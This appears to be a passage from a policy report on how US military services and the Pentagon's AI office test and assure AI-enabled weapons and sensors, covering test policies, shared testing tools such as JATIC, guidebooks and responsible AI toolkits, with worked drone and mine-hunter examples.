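Shanahan's remedy gives the center even less to do. He doubted that every update could go back to "some centralized T&E facility" during a war, and he suggested putting testers inside combat units, where they would wear a special patch as Top Gun graduates do. The National Academies committee had already reached a similar view on technical grounds. Forward units with poor data links will probably need people who can retrain and retest models on the spot and later send the new versions to a central system. If two Army battalions each retrain the drone's model for a month before sending it back, the Army itself will have two versions that nobody has compared.

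### Who tests AI in each service

The five services have only three main written test policies, because the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy and the Space Force to the Department of the Air Force. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual applies to all five services. In the table, "not public" means that no such document appears to be publicly available.

| Service | Main testers | Written test policy | Accepts the highest safety risks | Binding AI test rules of its own |
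|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Army Test and Evaluation Command, for both developmental and operational tests | Army Regulation 73-1 (2018) | Army acquisition executive | Not public |
| Navy | Program offices and systems commands; Operational Test and Evaluation Force | Secretary of the Navy Instruction 5000.2G (2022) | Navy acquisition executive | Not public |
| Marine Corps | Program offices; Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity | Same as the Navy | Navy acquisition executive | Not public |
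| Air Force | Air Force Test Center; Operational Test and Evaluation Center; Warfare Center | Directive 99-1 (2025) and Instruction 99-103 (2021, amended 2025) | Air Force acquisition executive | Not public |
| Space Force | Program offices; Space Training and Readiness Command | Same as the Air Force | Space acquisition executive, in the Department of the Air Force | Not public |

**Army.** The Army puts developmental and operational testing under one command, ATEC. ATEC's evaluation center also issues safety releases, which let soldiers handle a system in a trial before it has full approval. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, described how the center sped up these releases for Project Flytrap, a series of counter-drone experiments. The U.S. Army's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* begins, "Testing costs too much and takes too long.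 Guilty." It proposes collecting evidence throughout development instead of in one large test at the end.

In an undated paper, ATEC also wrote that it must build new infrastructure, processes and staff skills to evaluate AI. It has little time to do so, because the Army plans to start fielding its next command-and-control system in fiscal 2027. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that the system contains AI and other technology that the Army has never fielded before.

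Navy operational testers told GAO that the managers of most programs come to them early. Others stay away while they work through technical problems, and the current system gives them no reason to come sooner. Less is public about how the Marine Corps tests AI than about how the larger services do, and GAO's review did not cover the Marine Corps separately.

**Air Force and Space Force.** The Air Force divides testing among three organizations. The Air Force Test Center does developmental testing under the command that buys and maintains equipment, the Operational Test and Evaluation Center answers to the chief of staff, and the Warfare Center tests for the combat forces. The Department of the Air Force's *Test and Evaluation* (2025), a seven-page directive, sets broad policy that also applies to Space Force testers. The department's *Test and Evaluation* (2021), an instruction, provides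 the detail and created a role for a Space Force test office. It reprints the Pentagon's developmental test policy word for word and adds the department's own text.

Organizations within a service also write their own rules. Air Mobility Command, which flies the Air Force's transports and tankers, has a 54-page test instruction, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Research Test Review, Approval, and Oversight* (2025) runs to 29 pages. The argument from local knowledge supports such rules, since tanker crews know things about tankers that fighter pilots do not. But it also makes the choice to assign assurance to each service look arbitrary. If the Air Force can write one policy for tankers, fighters and satellites, it is harder to claim that a policy covering the Army as well must be too general.

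Authority to accept risk is divided differently. The Navy and the Marine Corps share an acquisition executive, while the Air Force and the Space Force share a test policy but have separate acquisition executives. No service appears to have published a rule on who must sign off when a contractor retrains a fielded model, although that may be the most frequent AI risk decision.

The case for assurance by each service rests on what the services know about land, sea, air and space, but their published rules include little of that knowledge as it applies to AI. It is presumably held in test plans, restricted documents and the memories of experienced people. If so, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a service's unusual test is based on experience.

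### The National Academies study of the Air Force

The fullest public review of one service's AI testing is now more than three years old. Air Force leaders had asked the National Academies to examine how their department tested AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The committee heard from Air Force test leaders, Pentagon officials, defense contractors, a safety team at the chipmaker NVIDIA and a group drafting an international safety standard. It also wrote a detailed case study of Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to find objects in drone video. It did not test any systems itself, and the National Academies acknowledged that a lack of formal guidance made it hard to assess the Air Force's methods.

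In 2023, the committee concluded that the department "cannot presently successfully incorporate AI-based solutions" and would remain unable to do so without much better testing. Project teams had made up their own procedures, which were inconsistent and would not work at a larger scale. The committee also found that most of those projects had followed sound commercial practice, and that the Air Force was no further behind than most other government agencies. So the study doesn't show that a central office would have done better at the time. The central operational test office had not yet published formal AI test guidance, and one of its officials told the committee that the Pentagon was "not where we need to be."

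The National Academies committee's main remedy was a senior official for AI testing, whom it called a "champion." In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of the 96th Operations Group, a test unit in Florida, a second job as chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed this but judged that the commander lacked the authority to change practice across the department. It wanted a general or senior civilian with money, staff and delegated powers who would report to the Air Force secretary. It advised against simply giving the job to the department's data and AI chief, because testing requires its own expertise. As a precedent, it cited the decision by General Mark Welsh, a former chief of staff, to put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of reviving experimentation.

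This amounts to centralization inside a service, which the Air Force has done before. It created its test center in 1951 to bring scattered testing under one organization, make practice consistent and reduce accidents. People now give much the same reasons for assurance above the services.

Some of what the committee wanted has since happened. The central manual of December 2024 filled the gap in guidance. The Air Force Test Pilot School ran its first course on testing AI, in partnership with Stanford University. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared an AI strategy for publication in April. But the department does not appear to have publicly named a champion with the recommended powers. In late 2025 GAO found that Air Force test policy still did not require repeated testing throughout development in every type of program. The Air Force accepted GAO's recommendations but said its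 existing policy already satisfied two of them at least in part.

### Human control under water and in the air

Some differences between services justify different tests. Suppose the Navy has a mine hunter that carries charges to destroy the mines it finds, and the Air Force has an armed drone with a live video link to its operator. The mine hunter works for 72 hours without contact, because radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and can give away the vehicle's position. Under DoD Directive 3000.09, the aim for both weapons is to keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended.

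People control the undersea vehicle before launch, when they set its area, its time limit and the objects it may attack. Testers therefore need to know whether the crew can predict what the vehicle will do with a given set of orders, and whether it will obey its limits without supervision. At 3 knots it covers about 400 kilometers in 72 hours. If its estimate of its position drifts by 0.2 percent of the distance traveled, it ends up 800 meters from its estimated position. If a shipping lane lies 500 meters outside the permitted area, the vehicle could set off a charge in the lane while its log records a position inside the boundary. Only a long test run, checked against an independent position fix, would expose this error. Testers should also break a sensor halfway through the run and see whether the vehicle stops.

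The aircraft's operator can intervene, so the main thing to measure is how fast. If the operator takes 6 seconds to notice a wrong target and decide to abort, and the link adds a second in each direction, an aircraft moving at 200 meters per second flies 1,600 meters before it receives the command. Testers should repeat the measurement with a tired operator who is watching four aircraft.

A single rule requiring that an operator be able to stop any attack within ten seconds would suit the aircraft. The mine hunter could meet the rule only by staying near the surface with an antenna up, where an enemy could find it. The Navy would have to make the vehicle less useful or seek a waiver, which would leave the vehicle with no test of human control.

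The example supports using different tests more than it supports having each service do its own assurance. If an enemy jams the aircraft's link for ten minutes, the aircraft flies 120 kilometers without an operator, and it needs the same kind of test as the mine hunter for that period. An Army robot that loses radio contact in a tunnel needs that test too. The tests differ because of how long each machine operates without its operator, which doesn't depend on the service that owns it.

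### Real differences and habit

Critics reply that many local standards have nothing to do with local conditions, and that some come from habit. *Analytics, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Engineering Directorate Mission -> Vision*, an undated memo by the head of a new directorate at the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), blames decades of organizing test centers around types of equipment for "tremendous organizational and technical debt." The Army's main test regulation dates from 2018, two years before the Pentagon reorganized its routes for buying weapons, so it has no procedures for any of the reorganized routes.

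Other standards come from program pressure. Testers often depend on the programs they test for money to buy digital tools. GAO reviewed eight weapon programs across the three military departments, and officials from nearly half had not consulted testers when they planned how to buy the weapon. Air Force testers said getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. A tester in that position may settle for whatever test the available data allow, and the compromise can become the standard for the next program. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that project officials have also acknowledged that they don't always follow the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines closely.

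GAO gave each military department the same three recommendations, on early advice from testers, repeated testing and regular feedback from users. The Army and the Air Force accepted all three. The Navy accepted two in part and rejected the one on user feedback. According to GAO, the Navy argued that its policy already covered the matter or that the Pentagon should update its own policy first, and none of its reasons were specific to naval operations. The services protect their budgets in a similar way. All three departments objected when GAO proposed that the Pentagon's technology chief review their research and testing budgets in advance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

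Habit and experience can be hard to separate even in a cockpit. The pilots who switched off DARPA's dogfighting program may have seen a crash coming, or they may have seen a safe maneuver that no human would fly. A four-step check could help tell the two apart, for a pilot's judgment or a service's whole standard:

1. The service names a fact about how it will use the system that explains why its test differs. "The vehicle has no contact for 72 hours" qualifies. "Our range closes at five" is a fact about testing.
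2. Someone outside the program checks that fact against flight logs, patrol reports or war plans.
3. Testers apply the other service's test, using existing data where they can, and see whether the verdict changes for the reason the service gave.
4. The service states what would make it change its test. If the mine hunter gets a reliable link and the Navy still refuses to measure an operator's reaction time, the old test was probably a habit.

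The service should write down its reason before it sees any results. Otherwise the people running a troubled program can look for a local condition to excuse a bad score.

Suppose an Air Force office leaves dusk out of its drone trials because its crews are said to fly only by day. The drone must find 85 percent of armored vehicles. It finds 90 percent by day and 60 percent at dusk, so the office reports 90 percent and passes it. Flight logs then show that one flight in five takes place at dusk. If each flight meets about the same number of vehicles, the drone finds only 84 percent in actual use (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60) and fails the requirement. If the logs had shown no flights at dusk, the Air Force would have been right to leave dusk out, even though the Army would still be right to include it in its own trials.

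Engineers could use a simulator to replay each maneuver that DARPA's pilots interrupted and let it run to the end. If most of the maneuvers end in a collision, the pilots' instinct belongs in the standard, but if most end safely, the pilots may need more time with the software. The result depends on how well the simulator matches the aircraft, and a poor match was part of the original problem.

Some differences fail the check but do no harm. The Army has one test command while the Air Force divides the work among three organizations, and nothing about land or air explains why. But if both services would reach the same verdict on the same drone, there is little reason to reorganize either. The check is least useful for new systems, which have no logs. A service can only predict how it will use a new drone, and it should record the prediction so that someone can compare it with the first year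 of flights.

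## The case for common methods with separate testing

Two testers can run the same detector on the same image and disagree about whether it found a tank. A detector draws a box around each vehicle it recognizes, and the testers must decide how closely that box has to match the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, for a score of 0.67. If the Army counts anything above 0.5 as a hit and the Air Force requires 0.75, the Army records a hit, while the Air Force records a miss and a false alarm.

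Nothing about land or air explains that difference. Under the middle position, a central office settles such matters by supplying the vocabulary, test methods, software and shared test infrastructure. Each service still chooses the conditions, runs the tests and decides whether to field the system. A service may have a good reason to depart from the common rule. For example, a missile that steers toward the center of the box probably needs the stricter one. In that case, the service can report both scores.

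Using common methods with separate testing gives each of the other two camps much of what it wants. Joint commanders get numbers they can compare, and people who know the operating conditions still choose the tests. Common methods also make the services' separate experiments more useful, because nobody can tell which approach worked best if each service measures success differently. The Army official who accepts the risk of an Army drone also remains accountable for that decision.

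It does much less about self-interest. An Army office can run the common software on images that it picked because the sky was clear.

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, is the main supporter of this position. Jane Pinelis, then its chief of AI assurance, said in CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) that the office's stakeholders "need different assurance levels, arguments, and evidence," and that a common framework let her team provide them. The developmental test office similarly publishes guidebooks for testers it does not command. Josh Wallin of CNAS also supports this position, with some reservations. He wants shared simulation tools but has warned against pushing every AI system through one process.

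The practical argument for common methods is that too few people understand learned models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a briefing, sets the goal of getting testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution." It also quotes a survey of programs that were already paying for their own test resources but still wanted department-wide support. The CDAO was not a neutral surveyor, because it had a product to offer those programs. Kitware, a software company that helps build the product, is not neutral either. Its *CDAO JATIC* describes military testing as "quite fragmented," with programs developing their own tools and little assurance that the tools will work together.

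### The four test frameworks

In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks to help testers plan. They cover the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and operations in realistic conditions. The Army's target-recognition drone can illustrate what each framework adds.

At the first stage, most of which can be done at a desk, testers measure how well the model performs on data that represent its mission. They also check the data for bad labels and for conditions missing from the images. Typical measures of performance are precision, recall, the loss of recall when images get darker or blurrier, and calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the labels to which it assigns 80 percent confidence are correct.

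At the second stage, testers check whether the model still works once engineers connect it to a camera, a chip and a radio. The CDAO lists functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. For the drone, testers could measure the delay between image and label, the number of crashes per flight hour, and any change in recall on the drone's own chip. If the chip needs two seconds per image and the drone flies at 20 meters per second, the drone travels 40 meters between processed images. It could pass a gap in the trees without processing an image taken through it, even if the model has high recall on stored images.

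Next, testers study the operator and the system together, to learn whether the operator understands the situation and makes good decisions. They measure workload, how long decisions take, and whether operators trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. For the Army's drone, they could test the rule that a soldier must confirm labels after sunset. Suppose the soldiers reject 12 of the 15 tractors that the drone mislabeled at dusk, but also reject 6 of the 171 armored vehicles that it found. Precision rises from 90 to 96 percent (165 of 172), but recall falls from 85.5 to 82.5 percent (165 of 200). With the safeguard, the drone no longer meets the Army's 85 percent recall requirement, which the model alone had met.

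The last stage is operational testing, where testers judge effectiveness (whether the unit accomplishes the mission), suitability (whether it can keep the drone working in the field) and survivability. They might record how many enemy columns the unit reports early enough for a commander to act, how many hours the drone flies between breakdowns, and how many drones the unit loses to jamming.

The frameworks are mostly lists of things to consider. The CDAO planned to follow them with technical studies, guidebooks for particular uses and "codebooks," which would give a tester of drone cameras something closer to instructions. In July 2026, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed the four frameworks but no codebooks. Any detailed guidance that does exist is hard for outsiders to find.

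### The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability

The CDAO's software program is further along, though it covers only the first stage. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) describes the vision for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) as an interoperable set of software for rigorous testing of models and algorithms. The office asked industry for prototypes that November. The result is mainly a collection of Python libraries, written by several companies and research groups, that testers can add to the software they already use.

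A tester of the Army's drone would probably start with the images. The DataEval library finds corrupt files, duplicates and inconsistent labels. It also measures how well a set of images covers the expected conditions, if someone has recorded the weather, camera angle and time of day for each image. One tool checks for misleading correlations. If every tank in the training images stands on sand and every tractor on grass, the model may learn to recognize sand, a problem that OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* calls "shortcut learning." Another tool estimates the error that no model could avoid with the available data, perhaps because tanks and tractors look identical from the drone's height. That estimate can keep the Army from paying a contractor to try to reach a score that the data makes impossible.

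Testers use other tools to check how a model copes with bad weather or deliberate deception, which DataEval does not test. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters clear images to imitate what a sensor might produce in poor conditions. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attacks the model with images designed to fool it. Other JATIC software marks the parts of an image that most influenced a label, so a tester can see whether the model responded to the turret or to the sand. After the model is fielded, DataEval can compare new images with the training images and warn that conditions have drifted.

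These libraries need a common format to work together. MAITE, the program's interface standard, defines five kinds of component: datasets, loaders that feed data to a model in batches, augmentations that alter the data, models, and metrics. An Air Force tester can then replace the Army's model in a test without changing the rest. Software can automatically check a component's format, but not all of its meaning. If one service's dataset counts an armored ambulance as an armored vehicle and another's does not, both can satisfy the format. MAITE also has no standard yet for assembling the components into a complete test, or for keeping a central record of how testers did so. Two services could therefore assemble identical components differently and get results that can't be compared.

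The CDAO said it limited JATIC to models because tools for testing them apply to many missions and systems, while the later stages require knowledge of the particular system and its use. Within model testing, the office started with image classification, which gives a whole image one label, and object detection, which locates and labels the things in it. Correct answers were probably also easiest to agree on for images, since people can usually settle whether a photograph contains a tank but may never agree on the best summary of an intelligence report. Bennet (2022), in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, listed language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation and performance monitoring among the out-of-scope issues.

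Anyone with a military, government or federally funded research center email address could join the program's code site in 2024. Several of the libraries are open source, so contractors can run them too. The CDAO offered a ready-made platform called RAVEN to offices that had no software of their own for managing and retraining models. The office has published evidence of demand, but there seems to be no public count of users or list of systems tested with JATIC.

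The program was still on the CDAO's list of resources in July 2026. Checkmaite, the application that combines the JATIC tools in one interface, began as a CDAO project, but the company OpenTeams now maintains it with help from volunteers (OpenTeams, *Checkmaite*). It still handles only classification and detection. Open maintenance may keep the software going through a reorganization, but a service that builds its tests on Checkmaite depends on people who have no obligation to it. Central staffing is also thin in a related area, as the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

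### Two guidebooks, neither of them binding

The developmental test office's two guidebooks overlap but address different problems. The first, published by the Department of Defense in February 2025, covers learned models in any system. It excludes AI that follows rules written by people because, for testing purposes, such a program is "just software." The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It includes machines that run on complex hand-written rules and excludes decision aids that only advise people.

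If the Navy's command software uses a learned model to merge reports, it therefore falls under the February guidebook alone. A ground robot that follows hand-written rules falls under the September one alone. The Navy's mine hunter falls under both if it recognizes mines with a learned model. If a soldier flies the Army's drone by remote control and the AI only labels what the camera sees, the September guidebook appears to exclude it as automation of a task in a human-operated system. If the drone chooses its own route, that guidebook applies.

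Much of the February guidebook covers data and how testers should work with the people who write contracts and requirements. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. A section covers the CDAO's four frameworks, so the CDAO and the office that issued the guidebook are at least directing testers to the same scheme. Later editions are supposed to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning in more detail.

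The September guidebook begins with the point that when no operator is steering, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It sorts the resulting problems into categories, such as vague requirements and unexplained components, and lists methods for them in a table. Some methods limit the damage from an early failure. For example, testers can try the software on a surrogate vehicle before they risk the real one, or certify a machine for one task at a time.

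The February guidebook calls itself "consensus-based guidance," and the September one says it "is not a directive." The CDAO's frameworks and JATIC are also optional. A program office can ignore all of them without breaking a rule, but it must follow the Department of Defense manual on operational testing.

The binding rules on AI thus apply most firmly late in a program, while the common methods for early work are only advisory. This arrangement does not suit learned models well. By the time an operational tester finds that every tank in the training data stood on sand, the contractor may have spent two years on the model.

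### Shared enemies, changing metrics and expendable aircraft

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) contains the most developed proposals for what else the services might share. One is a set of common, validated simulation tools for testers and contractors, which could include models of the environment, friendly forces and the enemy. Without a shared model, the enemy might hide its tanks under netting in an Army simulation but jam radar in an Air Force one. Each service's systems could then pass their own tests and face both tactics together for the first time in battle. A shared threat model would put both tactics in both simulations, but intelligence officers would have to keep revising it, or contractors would learn to beat the simulated enemy rather than the real one.

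The report recommends that program offices keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, and puts less weight on choosing the right ones at the outset, because technical scores may not track performance on the mission. The CDAO drew a stronger conclusion from its own work with programs: "Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system." This is a difficulty for common methods, because if the Army and the Air Force each change their metrics every few months, their results will soon stop being comparable. A possible compromise is to keep a small fixed set for comparison and let each program add and drop others as it learns. CNAS also recommends testable measures for the department's responsible AI principles, since testers can't do much with a word like "equitability" until someone defines a numerical measure for it.

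Test flight rules were developed for crewed aircraft, and CNAS argues that the department should adapt them to systems whose failure may cost money but won't kill a pilot. A range could let the Army's drone continue into a situation where it is likely to crash so that testers learn where it fails, though they would still need to protect people on the ground. A shared policy might help here more than shared software. Without a shared policy, one service's drone could look safer only because its range ended every flight early.

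CNAS also recommends contract language requiring developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure. Otherwise the system may contain "hidden AI," and testers won't use a common method if they don't know it applies.

### An assurance case for the vehicle detector

An assurance case, one of the methods in the September guidebook, is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. It is useful for seeing the limits of common methods. Suppose the Army learns that the soldiers' checks reduce recall but decides that a somewhat less sensitive drone is still worth having as a scout. It now claims that *the drone and its operator together find at least 75 percent of armored vehicles in temperate farmland, by day and at dusk*. That claim depends on five others.

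| Supporting claim | What a common method can fix | What needs local evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble what the drone will see | Checks for duplicates, wrong labels and missing conditions | The seasons, terrain, flying heights and enemy vehicles that the unit expects |
| The drone and its operator find enough vehicles | The definition of a hit, the formula for recall and the required level of confidence | The field exercise, and the reason why 75 percent is enough |
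| The model behaves the same on the drone's chip | A comparison of both versions on identical images | Flights with the real camera, in heat and vibration |
| Soldiers correct more errors than they introduce at dusk | A standard record of labels, decisions, delays and workload | Trials with typical soldiers who are tired and short of time |
| The Army will notice when conditions change | Software that compares new images with old ones | Whether the images get back to anyone, and who can ground the drone |

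The second row shows how the two columns depend on each other. In the exercise, the drone and the soldiers found 165 of 200 vehicles. A common statistical formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 87 percent, which supports the claim of 75 percent. But the calculation assumes 200 independent sightings. If the Army drove 20 vehicles past the drone ten times each, and the repeat sightings added almost no information, the exercise provided only about as much information as 20 independent trials. The interval then runs from about 61 to 93 percent, and the evidence no longer supports the claim. Every service can use the same formula, but only someone who knows how the Army ran the exercise can supply the right number of trials.

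In the fourth row, the soldiers removed 12 false alarms and lost 6 real vehicles, so they corrected more errors than they introduced. Whether that was a good trade depends on the mission. A commander who wants to avoid bombing farmers will value removing the 12 tractors, while one whose troops are about to cross the valley may care more about the 6 missed tanks. A central office can ensure that the report includes both numbers, but it has no general formula for weighing them.

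The written case also shows which evidence needs replacing after a change. If the contractor retrains the model, the Army needs new evidence for the second, third and fourth claims, though its evidence about the test images may still hold. If the same drone moves to Norway, the first claim fails, and the Army can tell this without running the model. Another service that wants to reuse the Army's results can start by checking the items in the right-hand column.

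The five-row format can still miss assumptions that the Army does not think to write down, such as that the enemy will not paint its tanks to look like tractors. It makes an argument easier to challenge but does not ensure that the argument is complete, and an office under pressure can fill in every row with weak evidence.

### Measuring what is easy

The usual worry about common tools is that they standardize what is easy to measure and push aside what matters. Two papers support this worry. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) says that methods for testing machine learning often rely on incomplete metrics and that testing is often cut off from the rest of development. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) judges many methods from AI research inadequate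 for military programs. Kristen Alexander, a co-author of the second paper, worked at the central operational test office, so the criticism came partly from an insider.

The objection can be tested against three known problems with the Army's drone. The drone mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk. The soldiers who check its labels reject some that correctly identify tanks. The Navy's command software has no field for "unconfirmed, dusk," so a Navy operator sees only the word "tank."

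JATIC's tools could help find the first problem if someone recorded the time of day for each image. They would not find the second, because no soldier takes part in a model test. The CDAO's framework on human use would prompt a tester to look for it, but the tester would have to design much of the test, since the September guidebook states that the department's measures for teams of people and machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature." The framework on systems integration covers interoperability, but an Army tester would find the third problem, the missing field, only by including the Navy's software in the test.

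So the objection is about right for the software and somewhat unfair to the frameworks, which name the harder questions but don't provide ways to answer them. The easy measurements are still useful, because a desk test that rejects a poor model in an afternoon leaves more range time for trials with soldiers. However, nothing makes an office use the time that way. JATIC includes a tool, Gradient, that turns test results into standard PowerPoint reports. A busy general may see a chart of recall and precision but no slide on the soldiers, because nobody had a standard way to make one.

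One remedy that would take fairly little work is to require every test report to cover all four stages and mark any that nobody has tested. The services could still choose their tests, but they could no longer omit a stage without saying so. The CDAO had something similar in mind when it referred to "implementing best practices as policy." It would need help from an office that can issue binding rules, and the services would lose some of their freedom.

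An error in a shared tool also affects every service that uses it. If simulated fog in a common toolkit is too thin, every service that relies on it will overrate its detectors in fog, and their matching results will seem to confirm each other. Five separate tools would probably have different faults, and the conflicting results might lead someone to suspect a problem. Real flights will always cost more than simulation, but the services can guard against shared errors by occasionally flying in real fog and comparing the results with the simulation.

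## Whether responsible AI toolkits produce consistent practice

The Pentagon has also tried common methods on questions much vaguer than whether an object in an image is labeled correctly. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the department has since tried to turn them into steps that project teams can follow. The CDAO wrote the shared guidance, and the components decided whether and how to use it. GAO later asked ten components what they had done, and their answers provide limited evidence of how this arrangement works.

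### From five principles to two toolkits

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* reprints the principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must use appropriate judgment and stay responsible for what the AI does. The department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources and design. Each system must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them for as long as it is in service. It must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch it off.

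Some of this is easy to apply to the Army's target-recognition drone. "Well-defined uses", for example, are close to what testers call operating conditions. "Equitable" is harder to apply, because one engineer could decide that it has no bearing on a tank detector, while another could take it as a reason to check whether the drone mislabels one region's farm vehicles more often than another's.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for implementing them. They cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, a shared ecosystem of tools and guidance, and the workforce. Most of the tenets concern how the department should organize itself, with little on how a drone should perform. The Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group where staff from the components could exchange information,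 was created the same month.

The implementation plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, followed in June 2022 and divides the work into 64 "lines of effort," or tasks. According to GAO, the plan gives the CDAO the central job of writing guidance and policy and leaves execution to the components, which must find the people and resources themselves. One of the first tasks completed was naming a responsible AI lead in each component. CDAO officials described the approach to GAO as federated and collaborative.

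The CDAO released the toolkit on November 14, 2023, and its launch notice, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), calls it a "key deliverable" of the plan. Much of the groundwork came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* recounts that the unit began applying the principles to its commercial prototypes in March 2020 and published its own guidelines in November 2021. The CDAO also drew on the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and described the result as a "minimum viable product," a first version that it would keep improving. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* mentions more than 70 software tools, mostly open-source ones that the office expected to replace with the department's own.

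A second toolkit, for generative AI, appeared on December 11, 2024, to put a department memo on the subject into practice. It keeps most of the first toolkit's structure and content and adds 33 tools, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It also has a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether it needs generative AI at all. For example, an office that wants a chatbot to find paragraphs in old maintenance manuals might conclude that a search engine would do. NATO has its own version of the toolkit.

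### One drone project in the toolkit

The main part of the toolkit is a long questionnaire called SHIELD, an acronym for its six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate, log for traceability, and detect problems through continuous monitoring. Suppose the Army's drone team opens it at the start of design.

The team first lists the laws and policies that apply to the drone and the harm it could do. It uses an accompanying risk guide to consider social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. For each risk, the team writes a "statement of concern" that stays with the project until the end, such as "At dusk the drone may label farm tractors as armored vehicles."

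Next the team has to make the concern measurable, so it decides that the drone may mislabel no more than 5 percent of tractors at dusk. The team chooses that limit itself because the toolkit has no thresholds. The team also records which failures it expects, how it would detect them, how it will measure users' understanding, and whether it can stop the system or return to an earlier version.

The toolkit then directs the team to software that might help. One kind warns that an image is unlike anything in the training data, and another estimates how uncertain the model is about a label. The team adds a warning for unfamiliar images and tests the drone again on 100 tractors at dusk, and the drone mislabels 12 of them.

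The questionnaire includes an instruction for poor answers such as the drone's 12 percent. If a project has not sufficiently addressed its statements of concern, CDAO directs it to repeat the two earliest stages, intake and ideation. Teams should also settle any item labeled "Gate" before moving to the next stage of development. But the toolkit is "a voluntary document and process" with no legal or policy authority, and projects may define the gates themselves because they know their own field best. The drone's program manager can therefore repeat the early stages, raise the limit to 15 percent, or carry on and record the problem as unresolved.

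In later questions about fielding, CDAO asks whether operational testing has taken place on the hardware that troops will use, whether user training worked, and whether people have a channel for raising concerns. Each item shows who on the team is responsible for it, who is accountable, who gives support or advice, and who only needs to know, so a lawyer can filter out the questions about image data.

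The team finishes with a written record that no particular person is required to read. The CDAO notes that its web application doesn't store the responses. The team can download them as a PDF, or as a data file that a colleague can load and continue. The most likely outside readers are lawyers and the officials who authorize software to run on military networks. If the Army turned the drone into an autonomous weapon, the senior reviewers might also read the record, because the CDAO suggests using the toolkit to show the required plan for following the ethical principles. With those readers, a thin answer could delay an approval. The unarmed drone doesn't need the senior review, so its record might not leave the program office.

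Suppose an Air Force team with a similar drone sets its limit at 15 percent, and its drone also gets 12 out of 100 wrong. The Air Force drone passes its gate and the Army's fails, even though both teams used the toolkit properly. The teams worked through the same problem in the same order and kept similar records, which has some value, but they would make different fielding decisions at the same error rate. The CDAO would not notice because it never receives the two limits.

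There may be a good reason for not collecting the answers, since people are probably franker about faults in a document that their superiors will not automatically see. But without them, the CDAO cannot count the projects that finish the questionnaire or compare what they decided. The office planned future versions of the toolkit with benchmarks for common kinds of model and a tool to establish who is accountable for each gate. These would have helped, but it is unclear whether either was ever finished. According to GAO, one CDAO branch also plans to gather lessons from the use of responsible AI tools across the department.

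### Which documents still apply

| Document | What it requires of a project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Little directly; Directive 3000.09 requires some weapon projects to show how they will follow them | No known withdrawal |
| Implementation plan (2022) | Nothing directly; it gives tasks to offices and components | CDAO still tracked its tasks in April 2026 |
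| Responsible AI toolkit (2023) | Nothing; voluntary | No known withdrawal or formal replacement |
| Generative AI toolkit (2024) | Nothing; a technical resource | No known withdrawal |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Faster adoption and new terms for buying models | In force |

The CDAO was still developing the toolkit in September 2025. Slides by its responsible AI chief (Johnson, 2025), which carry the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First," show a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" with only the most essential questions. They also list plans to map the questions to other standards, including the military's main standard on system safety.

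Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed what the department means by responsible AI. According to GAO, responsible AI now means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and a model's objectivity is a primary criterion for buying it. The strategy also required the CDAO to align existing AI policy with it. A team using the 2023 questionnaire and one using the 2026 strategy could both claim to practice responsible AI and mean rather different things. The strategy is an order from the secretary and the toolkit is optional, so the strategy prevails where they conflict.

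Renaming the CDAO has not formally changed any of this, although someone who described the office's internal workings to Vincent suggested that several senior posts were empty.

### What ten components told GAO

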